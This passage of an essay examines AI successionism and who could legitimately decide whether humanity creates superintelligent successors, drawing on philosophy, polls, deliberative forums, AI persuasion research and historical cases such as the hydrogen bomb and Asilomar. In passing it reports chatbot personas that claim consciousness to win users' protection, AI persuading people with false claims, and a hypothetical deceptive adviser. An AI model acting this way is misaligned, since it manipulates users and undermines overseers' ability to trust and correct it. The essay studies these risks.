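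The weighing could include living people's wish for humanity to continue, which even the person-affecting view can count. But that reason would disappear if people lost the wish, for example because someone persuaded them to give it up. *Why I am not a successionist* takes a firmer position, preferring a future with human descendants even if they spread more slowly and enjoy less total welfare than artificial successors would. It compares successionism to a case in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The chimpanzees could reasonably regret that, however well the llamas behaved, but they need not feel the same regret about evolving into something new.

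### The human prejudice

Peter Singer, the philosopher who popularised the word "speciesism", defined it as a bias towards the interests of one's own species. Critics of speciesism hold that comparable interests deserve equal consideration regardless of species, as *Science and Speciesism* explains. If they are right, preferring the human future in the first row is a prejudice.

The British moral philosopher Bernard Williams defended the preference in a lecture called "The Human Prejudice". Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, sets out the argument and defends it against Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu. Williams claimed that humans "matter more to us", not that they matter more to the universe, since he thought nothing matters to the universe. Critics who value rationality or self-awareness instead are in the same position, because those qualities also matter only to beings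 who care about them. Williams saw no neutral standpoint from which to show that reasoning is worth more than whatever insects do well.

Williams also imagined aliens, wiser and better than humans, who conclude that the world would improve if they removed us or painlessly rid us of our prejudices and cultural peculiarities. He suspected that opponents of speciesism would have to collaborate with the aliens, since they could not be sure that their reluctance was anything more than self-interest. He thought humans could resist out of loyalty to their species, as a people might resist assimilation by a stronger one. He knew such loyalties have often led to lies and violence, but did not think this discredited them all.

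Savulescu objects that species membership depends on chromosomes and the ability to interbreed, which are as arbitrary as skin colour. If we discovered that half of the people around us were made of silicon, we would probably not mind much, so biology cannot be what we value. Grau replies that Williams meant the everyday idea of a human being, which would include our silicon neighbours. His reply works, but it limits what Williams can be used to oppose. If the everyday idea can include silicon neighbours, it might one day include artificial minds that had grown up among people and shared their lives. Williams's loyalty would then give us much less reason to resist replacement by such descendants than by strangers.

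Williams also attacked the idea of an ideal observer who takes in everybody's suffering impartially. He thought anyone who really did so would find it unbearable and want to destroy the planet. Singer and Savulescu answered that the observer should take in happiness too. Grau doubts that happiness would much console a mind in such torment. I think Singer's position is stronger, because people can compare outcomes without anyone feeling all of them at once.

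Whether loyalty to humanity can outweigh a large gain in welfare depends on how that loyalty works. Suppose it counts one human life as much as two equally good artificial ones. If the resources for one human could support ten successors who lived 20 per cent better, those ten would count as much as six humans, and the weighing would still favour the successors. But loyalty usually rules out some exchanges, whatever the gain. Parents wouldn't give up a child for any number of cleverer ones. They also have no right to harm other people's children for the sake of their own, so loyalty would more readily permit humans to refuse to create successors than to mistreat successors who already existed.

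Some defenders of humanity would accept successors if humanity were doomed anyway. *Why I am not a successionist* accepts that people should then try to build a worthy one. The philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça argued similarly in the journal Philosophy & Technology in 2024. They hold that humanity has intrinsic value and that people should protect it, but that AI might carry on some of what is valuable about humans if extinction became unavoidable. The choice would then be between successors and nothing, and loyalty to humanity gives no reason to prefer nothing. But it is hard to know when extinction is unavoidable. A company that wanted to build a successor would have a motive to claim that humanity was doomed, and its own work might make that claim true.

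### Why the idea spreads

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit, the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, tries to explain the appeal of successionism. Kulveit argues that people who work on AI are uncomfortable because they want to think of themselves as good but know the arguments that AI could be disastrous. It is also sad to expect that machines will make one's own abilities pointless, and dreadful to think about extinction. An idea that casts the builders as heroes and the disaster as progress relieves all of these feelings, so Kulveit expects such ideas to spread among them whether or not they are true.

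Ideas that could lead people to favor artificial successors are already circulating, including contempt for humans as cruel apes, the comparison of speciesism with racism, the view of AI systems as our children, and the belief that history moves in one direction. Chatbots may spread more such ideas, because some of their personas gain users' help and protection by claiming to be conscious.

None of this shows that successionism is false, and Shiller's premises still need separate answers. Kulveit sets the question of truth aside while he gives the explanation. Comforting beliefs are sometimes correct, as when a patient is relieved to hear that a disease is curable. A reader commented that one could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI safety. But if successionism would spread through AI companies whether or not it was true, its popularity there is no reason to believe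 it.

Kulveit believes successionism is false and dangerous, and he offers some answers in an appendix. He points out that people can easily go from defending the claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable to assuming that the form likely to happen by default is good. He also distinguishes persuasion from moral insight. Personas of ChatGPT 4o have already persuaded some users to campaign for AI rights, though hardly anyone would want that model to run the future. He thinks humans should become much wiser, individually and collectively, before they consider handing control to anything.

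A commenter on *Alignment and succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that ruling out every form of succession now is illegitimate. Kulveit's last suggestion, to wait, largely meets this objection because waiting rules nothing out. But the suggestion assumes that people will still be choosing by their own values when they eventually decide.

### Choices that change the chooser

In 2006 the Israeli philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit described choices she called "big decisions", which change a person's core beliefs and desires and cannot be undone. The person knows this when choosing, and the option not taken continues to matter afterwards. Marriage, emigration and having children can all be big decisions. She told of a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become as boring as his friends who were parents. He eventually had a child and became boring in just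 that way, but he was happy. His choice was a mistake by his original values but not by his new ones. Ullmann-Margalit saw no higher standpoint from which he could have chosen between the two sets of values.

L. A. Paul, an American philosopher, raised a further problem, about knowledge, in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. To choose rationally, people are supposed to ask how good each outcome would be for them. Someone who has never tasted a durian cannot know what it tastes like, but the choice to try one matters little. In Paul's best-known example, becoming a vampire would reveal something one cannot imagine beforehand and would also change what one wants. A person considering it therefore cannot reliably judge its value by either their present or their future tastes. Paul thinks that having a first child is similar. She suggests that one may choose such a life to discover what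 it is like, instead of pretending to know how good it will be.

Sutton's sense of adventure is close to the curiosity that might lead someone to become a vampire. But launching a superintelligence out of curiosity would risk everyone's life, not mostly one's own as becoming a vampire does.

Both problems are greater when a species is choosing. The New Atlantis compares humans to our distant lemur ancestor, which could hardly have imagined a good human life, and predicts that machines will differ from us much more than we differ from the lemur. If humans merged with their successors, or lived under them for generations, they would be in the position that Paul describes. If the successors replaced humans outright, nobody who made the choice would learn what the result was like. The successors would learn, but they would owe their existence to the choice, so they could hardly be expected to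 regret it.

Human values have always changed between generations, as Sutton told Patel. But no force far more capable than people has ever been able to shape their values in its own favour. Suppose that in 2150 nine in ten people approve of their successors. If they would be just as likely to approve whether life had gone well or they had lost something precious, their approval isn't evidence of either. Williams's aliens could also have pointed to a contented population after painlessly removing our prejudices.

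Elizabeth Harman has argued that individuals can still choose well by relying on testimony, since someone who has never had a child can ask parents. But nobody has lived under a superintelligence, and the only witnesses with relevant experience might be systems that would gain from a favourable answer. Testimony is also less useful when people grow attached to whatever they chose. If parents and childless people are both glad of their choice, asking them will not show which choice is better.

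People could judge the future by their present values instead. This gives a definite answer about the contented population of 2150. If people today think that living as well-kept dependants would be a disaster, then it would be one, however much the dependants enjoyed it. But present values contain mistakes. If Europeans in 1700 had been able to fix their values for good, most would have kept slavery. Richard Pettigrew, who works on decision theory, proposes giving some weight to one's past, present and future values together. That may suit a person whose future values are her own. But a successor that could shape people's future values could change the result of this method, so people would have to exclude any values it had planted. They might count a change in values only if people reached it through reasons they could examine and reject. This test is hard to apply when the reasons come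 from a successor much better at persuasion than people are.

The remaining reply is to take only steps that people can reverse. They then don't have to value a whole unknown future at once, and each step gives them some of the experience that Paul says they lack. But Ullmann-Margalit also saw the weakness in this, which is that people "drift" into big decisions by carrying on as usual, and notice only afterwards that their lives have changed. Suppose machines make 10 per cent of a society's important decisions, and people will always accept 10 percentage points more than they are used to. At the start they would refuse anything above 20 per cent. But if they have time to get used to each step, after nine steps the machines will make every important decision, without anyone having accepted more than seemed reasonable at the time. Nobody would then want to reverse the steps, even if they still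 could.

One safeguard would be to write down, before the first step, what would count as going too far. Another would be to leave some communities out of the change, so that people whose values the machines had not shaped could compare the two ways of living. Everyone else would have to agree in advance to be bound by these communities' verdict, because by the time it came they might see nothing wrong with the change.

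## Who could decide for humanity

A group makes a collective decision when it considers a question and settles it by a procedure whose result its members have agreed in advance to be bound by, whether or not they like it. Societies also change without making such decisions. For example, a thousand households might each choose to drill a well and together use up their village's water, though the village never decided to do so. A vote on whether to ration water would have been a collective decision, whatever the outcome.

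Humanity could create its successors in the same way. Companies train models, investors fund them and customers subscribe, each for their own reasons, and none of them has to consider whether humanity should hand over its future. Buying the products does not show that people want successors, because a subscriber who wants help with letters has expressed no view on superintelligence. Cancelling the subscription would not stop anyone from building it either.

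### Grounds for legitimacy

A collective decision is not always legitimate, because the procedure behind it can bind people who never had a say in that procedure. Legitimacy might come from consent, a majority vote, delegation to governments, or terms that can be justified to each person affected. To compare these sources of legitimacy, suppose a new technology would make nearly everyone slightly healthier but give each of 8 billion people a one-in-a-million chance of dying from it. About 8,000 people would die, and nobody could know beforehand who.

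Doctors ask for a patient's consent before they operate. If creating artificial successors required everyone's consent, it could never go ahead, because someone among 8 billion people would certainly refuse. The same requirement would rule out air travel, since planes occasionally crash onto people who never agreed to the risk. Some philosophers appeal instead to what people would agree to if they thought clearly, but predicted consent is not actual consent, and whoever makes the prediction is the one deciding.

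A majority vote removes any single person's veto, but it lets 51 per cent of people impose the risk on the other 49, even if only the majority benefits. In ordinary politics, the losers accept this partly because they may win the next election and repeal the law. They could not hope to undo the creation of a superior successor. Häggström's demand for a solid majority of the world's population would protect the losers better, but a higher threshold would also make it easier for a healthy minority to keep a cure from the sick.

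Governments already impose small risks when they license chemical plants or set speed limits, and in a democracy citizens can vote them out. But a government has authority over, at most, its own citizens, and many governments hold no free elections. The United States and China together have about a fifth of the world's people. If both approved creating artificial successors, the other four fifths would bear the same risk without a say.

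The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed in 1998 that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. In this example, the answer depends on when people judge. Beforehand, each person might accept a tiny risk in return for better health. Afterwards, 8,000 people have died so that others could be slightly healthier, and their deaths are a far stronger ground for complaint than slightly worse health would have been. Judging afterwards would rule out most roads and medicines, so judging beforehand is more practical. Judging beforehand can still be stricter than a vote. In Bostrom's example of a superintelligence that adds 20 years to every life, a 30 per cent risk of extinction is worth taking for someone with 8 years left but not for a child with 70, so elderly voters could approve a risk that the child could reasonably reject.

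People not yet born cannot consent or vote. A government can appoint someone to speak for them, as Wales has done since 2016 with its Future Generations Commissioner, but living people choose the commissioner and may ignore the advice. Scanlon's test gives future people some protection. If the technology left behind a poison that endangered people in 2200, they could object to bearing the risk. But if humanity went extinct, the people who were never born could not object, so the test does more to protect future people from pollution than to ensure that they exist.

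Unanimous consent is impossible, and requiring it would make refusal illegitimate too, since some people want the benefits. A more reasonable standard would combine the other grounds. If large majorities in most countries approved a launch, on terms that were a fair bargain even for the child, the decision would be hard to call illegitimate.

### Who decides now

No one makes this choice on humanity's behalf today. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model it as a game between two states, because so few countries have the necessary computing power and talent. Each state decides whether to race or pause according to its own interests, even though an uncontrolled superintelligence would ruin everyone. This may be how states behave, but a state that reasoned this way would consider the danger to its own people and not the danger to anyone else.

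The few who decide have strong interests in the answer. President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Roussel and colleagues mention that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. A judge who owned shares in a company would have to withdraw from a case against it. Developers know more about their systems than anyone else, so whoever decided would need to hear from them, but developers would not need a vote to give evidence.

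In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) point out that people who care a great deal about their own long-term survival may want superintelligence soon enough to save their lives. An ageing president or company founder might therefore be in more of a hurry than a younger population. Bostrom and colleagues look for policies that people with very different values could support, such as more work on safety. This is a good way to find preparations that nearly everyone can accept, but it cannot settle when to launch. As they acknowledge, how much weight to give early benefits depends on a person's values.

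### The unilateralist's curse

Even people with no selfish motives could decide badly if each of them can act alone. When any member of a group can take a step on behalf of everyone, the member who most overestimates the step's value is the most likely to take it. The philosophers Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose that superintelligence would be unsafe, that ten developers can build it, and that each independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60 per cent. This leaves a chance of about 40 per cent that at least one wrongly judges it safe and builds it. If they agreed that nobody would build it until at least two judged it safe, the chance would fall to about 9 per cent. If they required three, it would be about 1 per cent.

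These figures assume that the developers make their mistakes independently. Requiring more of them to approve reduces the risk only if they rely on different evidence. If all ten relied on the same flawed test, they would all make the same mistake, and the chance of building would be 5 per cent whether the rule required one approval or ten.

A veto can produce the opposite error, blocking a project that is safe. If superintelligence were safe and each of ten developers had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, a rule that let any one of them block it would do so 40 per cent of the time. But after a veto the developers could run more tests and reconsider, which they could not do after a launch.

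The curse complicates efforts to prevent tyranny. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) want many parties in many countries to have access to the most advanced AI, so that no small group can seize power. But if twenty developers could build superintelligence instead of ten, the chance that at least one misjudged it would rise from 40 to 64 per cent. A possible solution is to give many parties a veto over any launch, so that none could launch alone, as some bank vaults open only when two people use their keys.

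### What the public says

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories as different as Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. By June 2026 the institute had counted 134,015 signatures.

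Stuart Russell, who also signed, described the statement as simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures. But its condition of strong public buy-in would keep even a safe superintelligence prohibited if people did not want it. The statement does not define strong buy-in or specify whether it must come from one country or the whole world.

The institute also commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 per cent thought developers should either wait to build superhuman AI until it had been shown to be safe and controllable, or never build it. The full results, in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), show that 30 per cent chose "never" and 34 per cent would allow it on those conditions. Max Tegmark, the institute's president,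 said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", because only 5 per cent wanted development as quickly as possible. His figure includes people who were unsure or were content with ordinary commercial development.

Polls in 2026 found similar unease. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63 per cent held that view and 19 per cent were satisfied with the pace. The Los Angeles Times article reports an October poll in which 64 per cent called development too fast and 27 per cent called it about right. The summer's security incidents do not seem to have changed many minds, although the polls are harder to compare because Pew let people answer "not sure" and 16 per cent did. About eight in ten people in the October poll thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under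 human control. Slightly fewer than half thought the same about competing with China, Trump's reason for not slowing down.

Survey answers depend heavily on the alternatives offered. In June the AI Policy Institute, a research group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Given a choice between no regulation and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, 63 per cent chose the ban and 17 per cent chose no regulation. Given a choice between the same ban and mandatory safety standards, 21 per cent chose the ban and 66 per cent chose standards. A campaigner could cite the survey to claim that most voters want a ban or that few do. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

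In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82 per cent also agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. People tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them, so the true share may be lower, but only 8 per cent disagreed. The polls are good evidence that most Americans oppose an uncontrolled race, but much weaker evidence about whether they would approve a launch that experts considered safe. Americans are also only about 4 per cent of humanity.

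### Assemblies and deliberative polls

People polled about superintelligence have usually had no reason to study it. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample, give them balanced information, let them question experts and discuss the issue in small groups, and then survey them again. A control group answers the same questions without deliberating. A citizens' assembly is usually smaller and meets for longer, and its members write recommendations together. DemocracyNext, which promotes such assemblies, counts more than 1,000 assemblies and similar forums worldwide. It credits them with reducing polarisation but admits they are slow, expensive and hard to scale.

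Deliberation can change opinions a great deal. In 2019 about 500 American voters met in Texas for a long weekend to discuss national policy. Among the Republicans, support for requiring undocumented immigrants to leave the country before applying to live there fell from roughly 80 per cent to 40.

Several recent forums have considered narrower questions about AI than whether to create a superintelligence. In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to discuss algorithms that make decisions about consumers. A month later, 503 people in the United States and India considered how companies should develop AI agents. Stanford FSI, an institute at the same university, lists Microsoft and Meta among the companies involved, so the results could reach developers, although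 the companies could ignore them.

In French-speaking Switzerland, the EPFL AI Center recruited an assembly of 40 people from 7,000 randomly selected addresses. Its *Citizen's Assembly on AI* says that the members made 20 proposals centred on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control. In Britain, the Edinburgh Futures Institute has recommended a standing citizens' assembly on AI and society.

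*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* comes closest to a before-and-after measurement of views on extinction. The Harvard audience's average estimate of the risk was 50.5 per cent before the event, and the median afterwards was 70 per cent among the 89 people who answered both surveys. The size of the shift is uncertain because an average and a median are not directly comparable. The audience had also chosen to attend an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and one of the book's authors helped to run the survey.

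In Bryson Gillette's poll, 79 per cent of the people who knew most about what AI can already do considered possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 per cent of those who knew least. This is only weak evidence that better information would make people more cautious, because the knowledge test asked whether AI can deceive people and resist shutdown, and people who had read about its dangers were likely to score well. People who called themselves advanced or expert users were more favourable than average to unrestricted development, and 52 per cent of those who worked in AI supported it. Nobody yet knows whether studying superintelligence for several weekends would make a representative group more or less willing to develop it.

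### AI in the debate

AI might make it practical for millions of people to deliberate. The 503 participants in the United States and India held their discussions on an AI-assisted platform. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that people generally preferred AI-written summaries of their group's common ground to those written by human mediators. Chatbots can also answer participants' questions at any hour and in many languages.

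The same technology can be used to argue for one side. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a study from June that they later extended. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how much further each kind of persuader moved people's ratings than a neutral chat did.

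| Persuader | Number of people | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI systems | — | About 13 |

The debaters chose the topics, prepared for hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

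The AI systems did better mainly because they supplied more information. They replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims predicted how persuasive a conversation was. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

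When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, typically ten months later, most of the effect had faded. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. This is reassuring about ordinary politics, where voters can change their minds, but persuasion that lasted only until the vote could still decide an irreversible question.

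Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI. If 64 per cent of the public opposed superintelligence and the same share of them switched, opposition would fall to 33 per cent. A real campaign would probably change far fewer minds, because it would have to persuade people to have these conversations without pay, and they may hold firmer views on extinction than on ordinary policies. But the companies that want to build superintelligence also control what their chatbots will argue for, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI suppliers could use this power to sway a debate.

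An assembly could protect itself by limiting the length and speed of AI messages, giving both sides the same systems and having people check the claims. Such rules would be much harder to apply to millions of people's conversations with chatbots at home.

### Leaving the question to AI advisers

Perhaps people should put off the hardest questions until AI can help answer them. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a common view that humanity will either fail to align superintelligence and permanently lose power, or succeed and use it to solve every other problem. An aligned adviser might reason about ethics better than any assembly and consult billions of people individually. If so, humanity would need to solve only alignment without AI's help.

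MacAskill and Moorhouse think it is often a mistake to wait for such advisers, because some problems will arise before they exist and some solutions will work only if people adopt them early. An agreement to share power, for example, is easier to reach while nobody knows who will end up with it. Rapid progress would also leave people less time to consider advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the past century happening ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

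Asking a superintelligent adviser whether to create superintelligence is also circular, because people would have to create one before they could ask. They would also need to know it was aligned, which is much of what they wanted to find out. An honest adviser and a deceptive one might both recommend going ahead, so the recommendation would not show which kind they had. Somebody would also have had to choose the values the adviser was aligned with, and would need the authority to choose them for everyone.

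Using weaker advisers avoids part of the circularity. A system that people could still switch off might find an error in a safety argument, which people could then confirm for themselves. This works less well for questions of value, where there is no similar check, and METR found that current systems are worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. People also cannot judge an adviser by how convincing it is if they are as bad at spotting false claims as Hackenburg and colleagues found. They could compare advisers from rival companies, but models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, like the ten developers who rely on one flawed test.

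MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend building and testing AI tools for collective decisions now, so that people already use them widely when progress speeds up. Such tools could help an assembly understand the risks or learn what people in other countries want, but they could not give the assembly authority over people who never agreed to it.

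## Earlier attempts to weigh a technology before creating it

Scientists and governments have already tried, without AI advisers, to weigh dangerous technologies before anyone built them. American officials argued over the hydrogen bomb in 1949, three years before the first test. In 1974, molecular biologists halted some of their own experiments. In 2024, another group of scientists called on the world not to create a kind of bacterium that nobody yet knows how to make.

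### The hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy nuclei. A hydrogen bomb uses the heat of an atomic explosion to fuse the nuclei of deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen, and more deuterium makes a bigger explosion. American physicists began considering a hydrogen bomb in 1942. According to *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), Edward Teller's first rough equations suggested that the bomb might ignite the light elements in the earth's crust. Better calculations that summer indicated that it would not. The physicists could check for this catastrophe on paper because they understood nuclear reactions well.

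After the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949, some American scientists and politicians called for a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The civilian commission in charge of American nuclear weapons consulted its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Eight of the nine members met on 29 and 30 October, and none endorsed the programme. They gave a determined effort a "better than even chance" of producing the weapon within five years. They also wrote that only a full test could show whether a design worked, and that only the difficulty of delivering the bomb would limit its power.

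The members disagreed about how firmly the United States should renounce the hydrogen bomb. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wrote that nobody should ever produce it. They argued that an American programme would not deter the Soviets from starting their own, and that America could answer a Soviet attack about as effectively with atomic bombs as with hydrogen bombs. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the hydrogen bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they wanted the United States to renounce it only if the Soviets made a similar pledge. They thought that instruments could probably detect a test by any country that broke its pledge.

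The five commissioners then split three to two against developing the hydrogen bomb in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949), a memorandum to President Truman. Henry Smyth, who opposed the bomb, pointed out that a refusal was "more easily reversed" than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Arrow, Fisher and Henry worked out this argument from option value 25 years later. Gordon Dean feared that renouncing the bomb would give the Soviets a monopoly on it. He wanted to propose arms control to them in secret and build the bomb if they refused.

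The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949), the heads of the armed forces, called a Soviet monopoly "intolerable" and predicted that an American refusal would not stop anyone else. The following January, they answered the advisers' moral objection by writing that war itself was immoral, so it was folly to argue over which weapon was more immoral.

Truman wanted to decide without a public debate, and in November he forbade government employees and advising scientists to discuss the hydrogen bomb publicly. On 31 January 1950 a committee of three senior officials recommended going ahead at least as far as a test, and he approved this in a seven-minute meeting. Truman (1950) told the public in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* that the work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control of atomic energy. Galison and Bernstein cite a poll in which 73 per cent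 of Americans supported the bomb and 18 per cent did not. But 45 per cent wanted to seek an agreement with the Soviets first, and by March that had risen to 68 per cent.

According to the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, Truman's advisers had asked whether a programme to find out if the bomb was feasible would prejudge more fundamental decisions. The programme seems to have done so. On 10 March, less than six weeks after his announcement, Truman secretly ordered preparations for production, although nobody knew whether the bomb would work. News that Klaus Fuchs, a former Los Alamos physicist, had spied for the Soviets helped push him to give the order.

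Calculations in 1950 showed that Teller's original design had serious problems, but in 1951 he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a better one. Oppenheimer then dropped his opposition. Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* attributes this largely to his belief that the Soviets would eventually build the bomb anyway. He also told a hearing in 1954 that the new design was "technically so sweet" that one could not argue about it. In 1952 a government panel he chaired still advised against the first test. The United States held it on 1 November, destroying a small Pacific island, and the Soviets tested a comparable bomb in 1955.

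The advisers had reasonably good foresight. The hydrogen bomb took three years, within their estimate of five, and was as destructive as they had expected. The majority underestimated the Soviets, doubting they would succeed within ten years when they needed only six. But supporters and opponents of building the bomb shared no standard for comparing its threat to whole populations with the danger of facing a hydrogen bomb without having one. Truman could stop only the American programme. He had won an election and had the legal authority to decide, but his secrecy order kept voters from hearing the people who knew most, and the rest of the world had no say.

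Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, asked how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. He was probably right about Stalin. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. York, who had directed a laboratory that designed such weapons, nevertheless concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advisers had been basically correct.

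These two judgements are compatible. The United States could have waited without relying on Soviet goodwill, because it expected to detect a Soviet test and could have deterred an attack with atomic bombs while it caught up. Waiting would be far riskier if the first country to build a technology could overpower all the others at once, as some people fear superintelligence would allow.

### Recombinant DNA

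In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. They mostly used *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, and some of them worried that a strain carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. In a July 1974 letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists to put off two kinds of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. One kind would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses. The eleven signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped develop the technique. According to The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?*, the halt was voluntary and widely accepted.

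In February 1975, 155 people met for four days at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues reported in *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) that most research on recombinant DNA could go ahead with precautions that matched its estimated danger. For the safest experiments, biologists needed little more than laboratory coats, disinfectant and a ban on eating at the bench. The most dangerous ones required airlocks, showers on the way out and treatment of the exhaust air. Riskier work also required weakened bacteria that could hardly multiply outside the laboratory. The participants deferred a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs. They admitted that they could barely estimate the risks and planned to revise the rules as they learned more.

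The National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, issued guidelines based on these recommendations in June 1976. It relaxed them within a few years, as experience suggested that the dangers were smaller than people had feared. The bacteria covered by the guidelines have caused no known epidemic, and since 1982 diabetics have been able to use human insulin made by such bacteria.

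The biologists could foresee little in 1975, but they could learn more by starting with safe experiments and weakened strains. They also had the power to act, since few laboratories had mastered the technique and most depended on public grants.

The Asilomar scientists' right to decide for everyone was much weaker. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues explain in their *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that they invited people who did recombinant DNA research or were considering it, experts who could help assess the hazards, and people chosen by the session chairmen. Twenty-one journalists attended, but the organisers did not seek official government representatives. The participants voted on the rules for their own work by a show of hands. The organisers wanted a frank discussion, which is a good reason to hold a small meeting of experts, but this gave the experts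 no authority over people who might catch an escaped germ.

Critics also complained that the scientists had framed the question too narrowly. The programme included ethics and law, but the recommendations dealt with how to do the experiments safely and barely covered what people might use them for. The organisers had left biological weapons and altering human genes off the agenda, although the Soviet Union was then starting a secret programme to apply the new genetics to weapons. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected in 1976 that people could not recall a new form of life the way they could stop splitting the atom.

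In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council suspended the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT that summer and asked a panel of residents to study them. Early in 1977 the residents approved the research with extra safeguards. Their decision suggests that the scientists' rules were reasonable and that people outside the field could have judged them from the start.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right glove. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. An ordinary bacterium cannot evolve into one, because evolution proceeds in small steps and everything would have to reverse at once. Biologists, however, might eventually build one.

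In December 2024 *Science* published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024), a warning by 38 scientists, some of whom had long hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. The scientists reported that most of them had at first doubted the danger was serious, but changed their minds after examining how other organisms defend themselves against bacteria.

Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins were hard to cut into the fragments that alert immune cells, and they did not reliably trigger antibodies. A mirror bacterium that entered through a small wound might therefore multiply unchecked in people, animals or plants. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to digest it.

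Mirror bacteria would have more trouble finding food, because many nutrients have the wrong handedness for them. But some nutrients have no handedness, and *E. coli* can grow on these alone. Suppose that ordinary bacteria in a pond triple every day and that viruses and predators kill two thirds of them, so their number stays the same. A mirror strain that multiplied by only 1.5 a day would still outcompete them if almost nothing killed it, even though it grew more slowly. After a month it would be nearly 200,000 times as numerous, as long as the food lasted.

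Biologists could make mirror bacteria depend on a chemical that doesn't occur in nature, so they would die outside the laboratory. Adamala and colleagues do not think this would be enough, because the bacteria might evolve a way around the safeguard and someone who obtained them could remove it fairly easily. People also could not spread antibiotics or resistant crops across whole ecosystems. Adamala and colleagues conclude that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They would allow research on individual mirror molecules, which might make long-lasting medicines and which chemists can produce without mirror bacteria.

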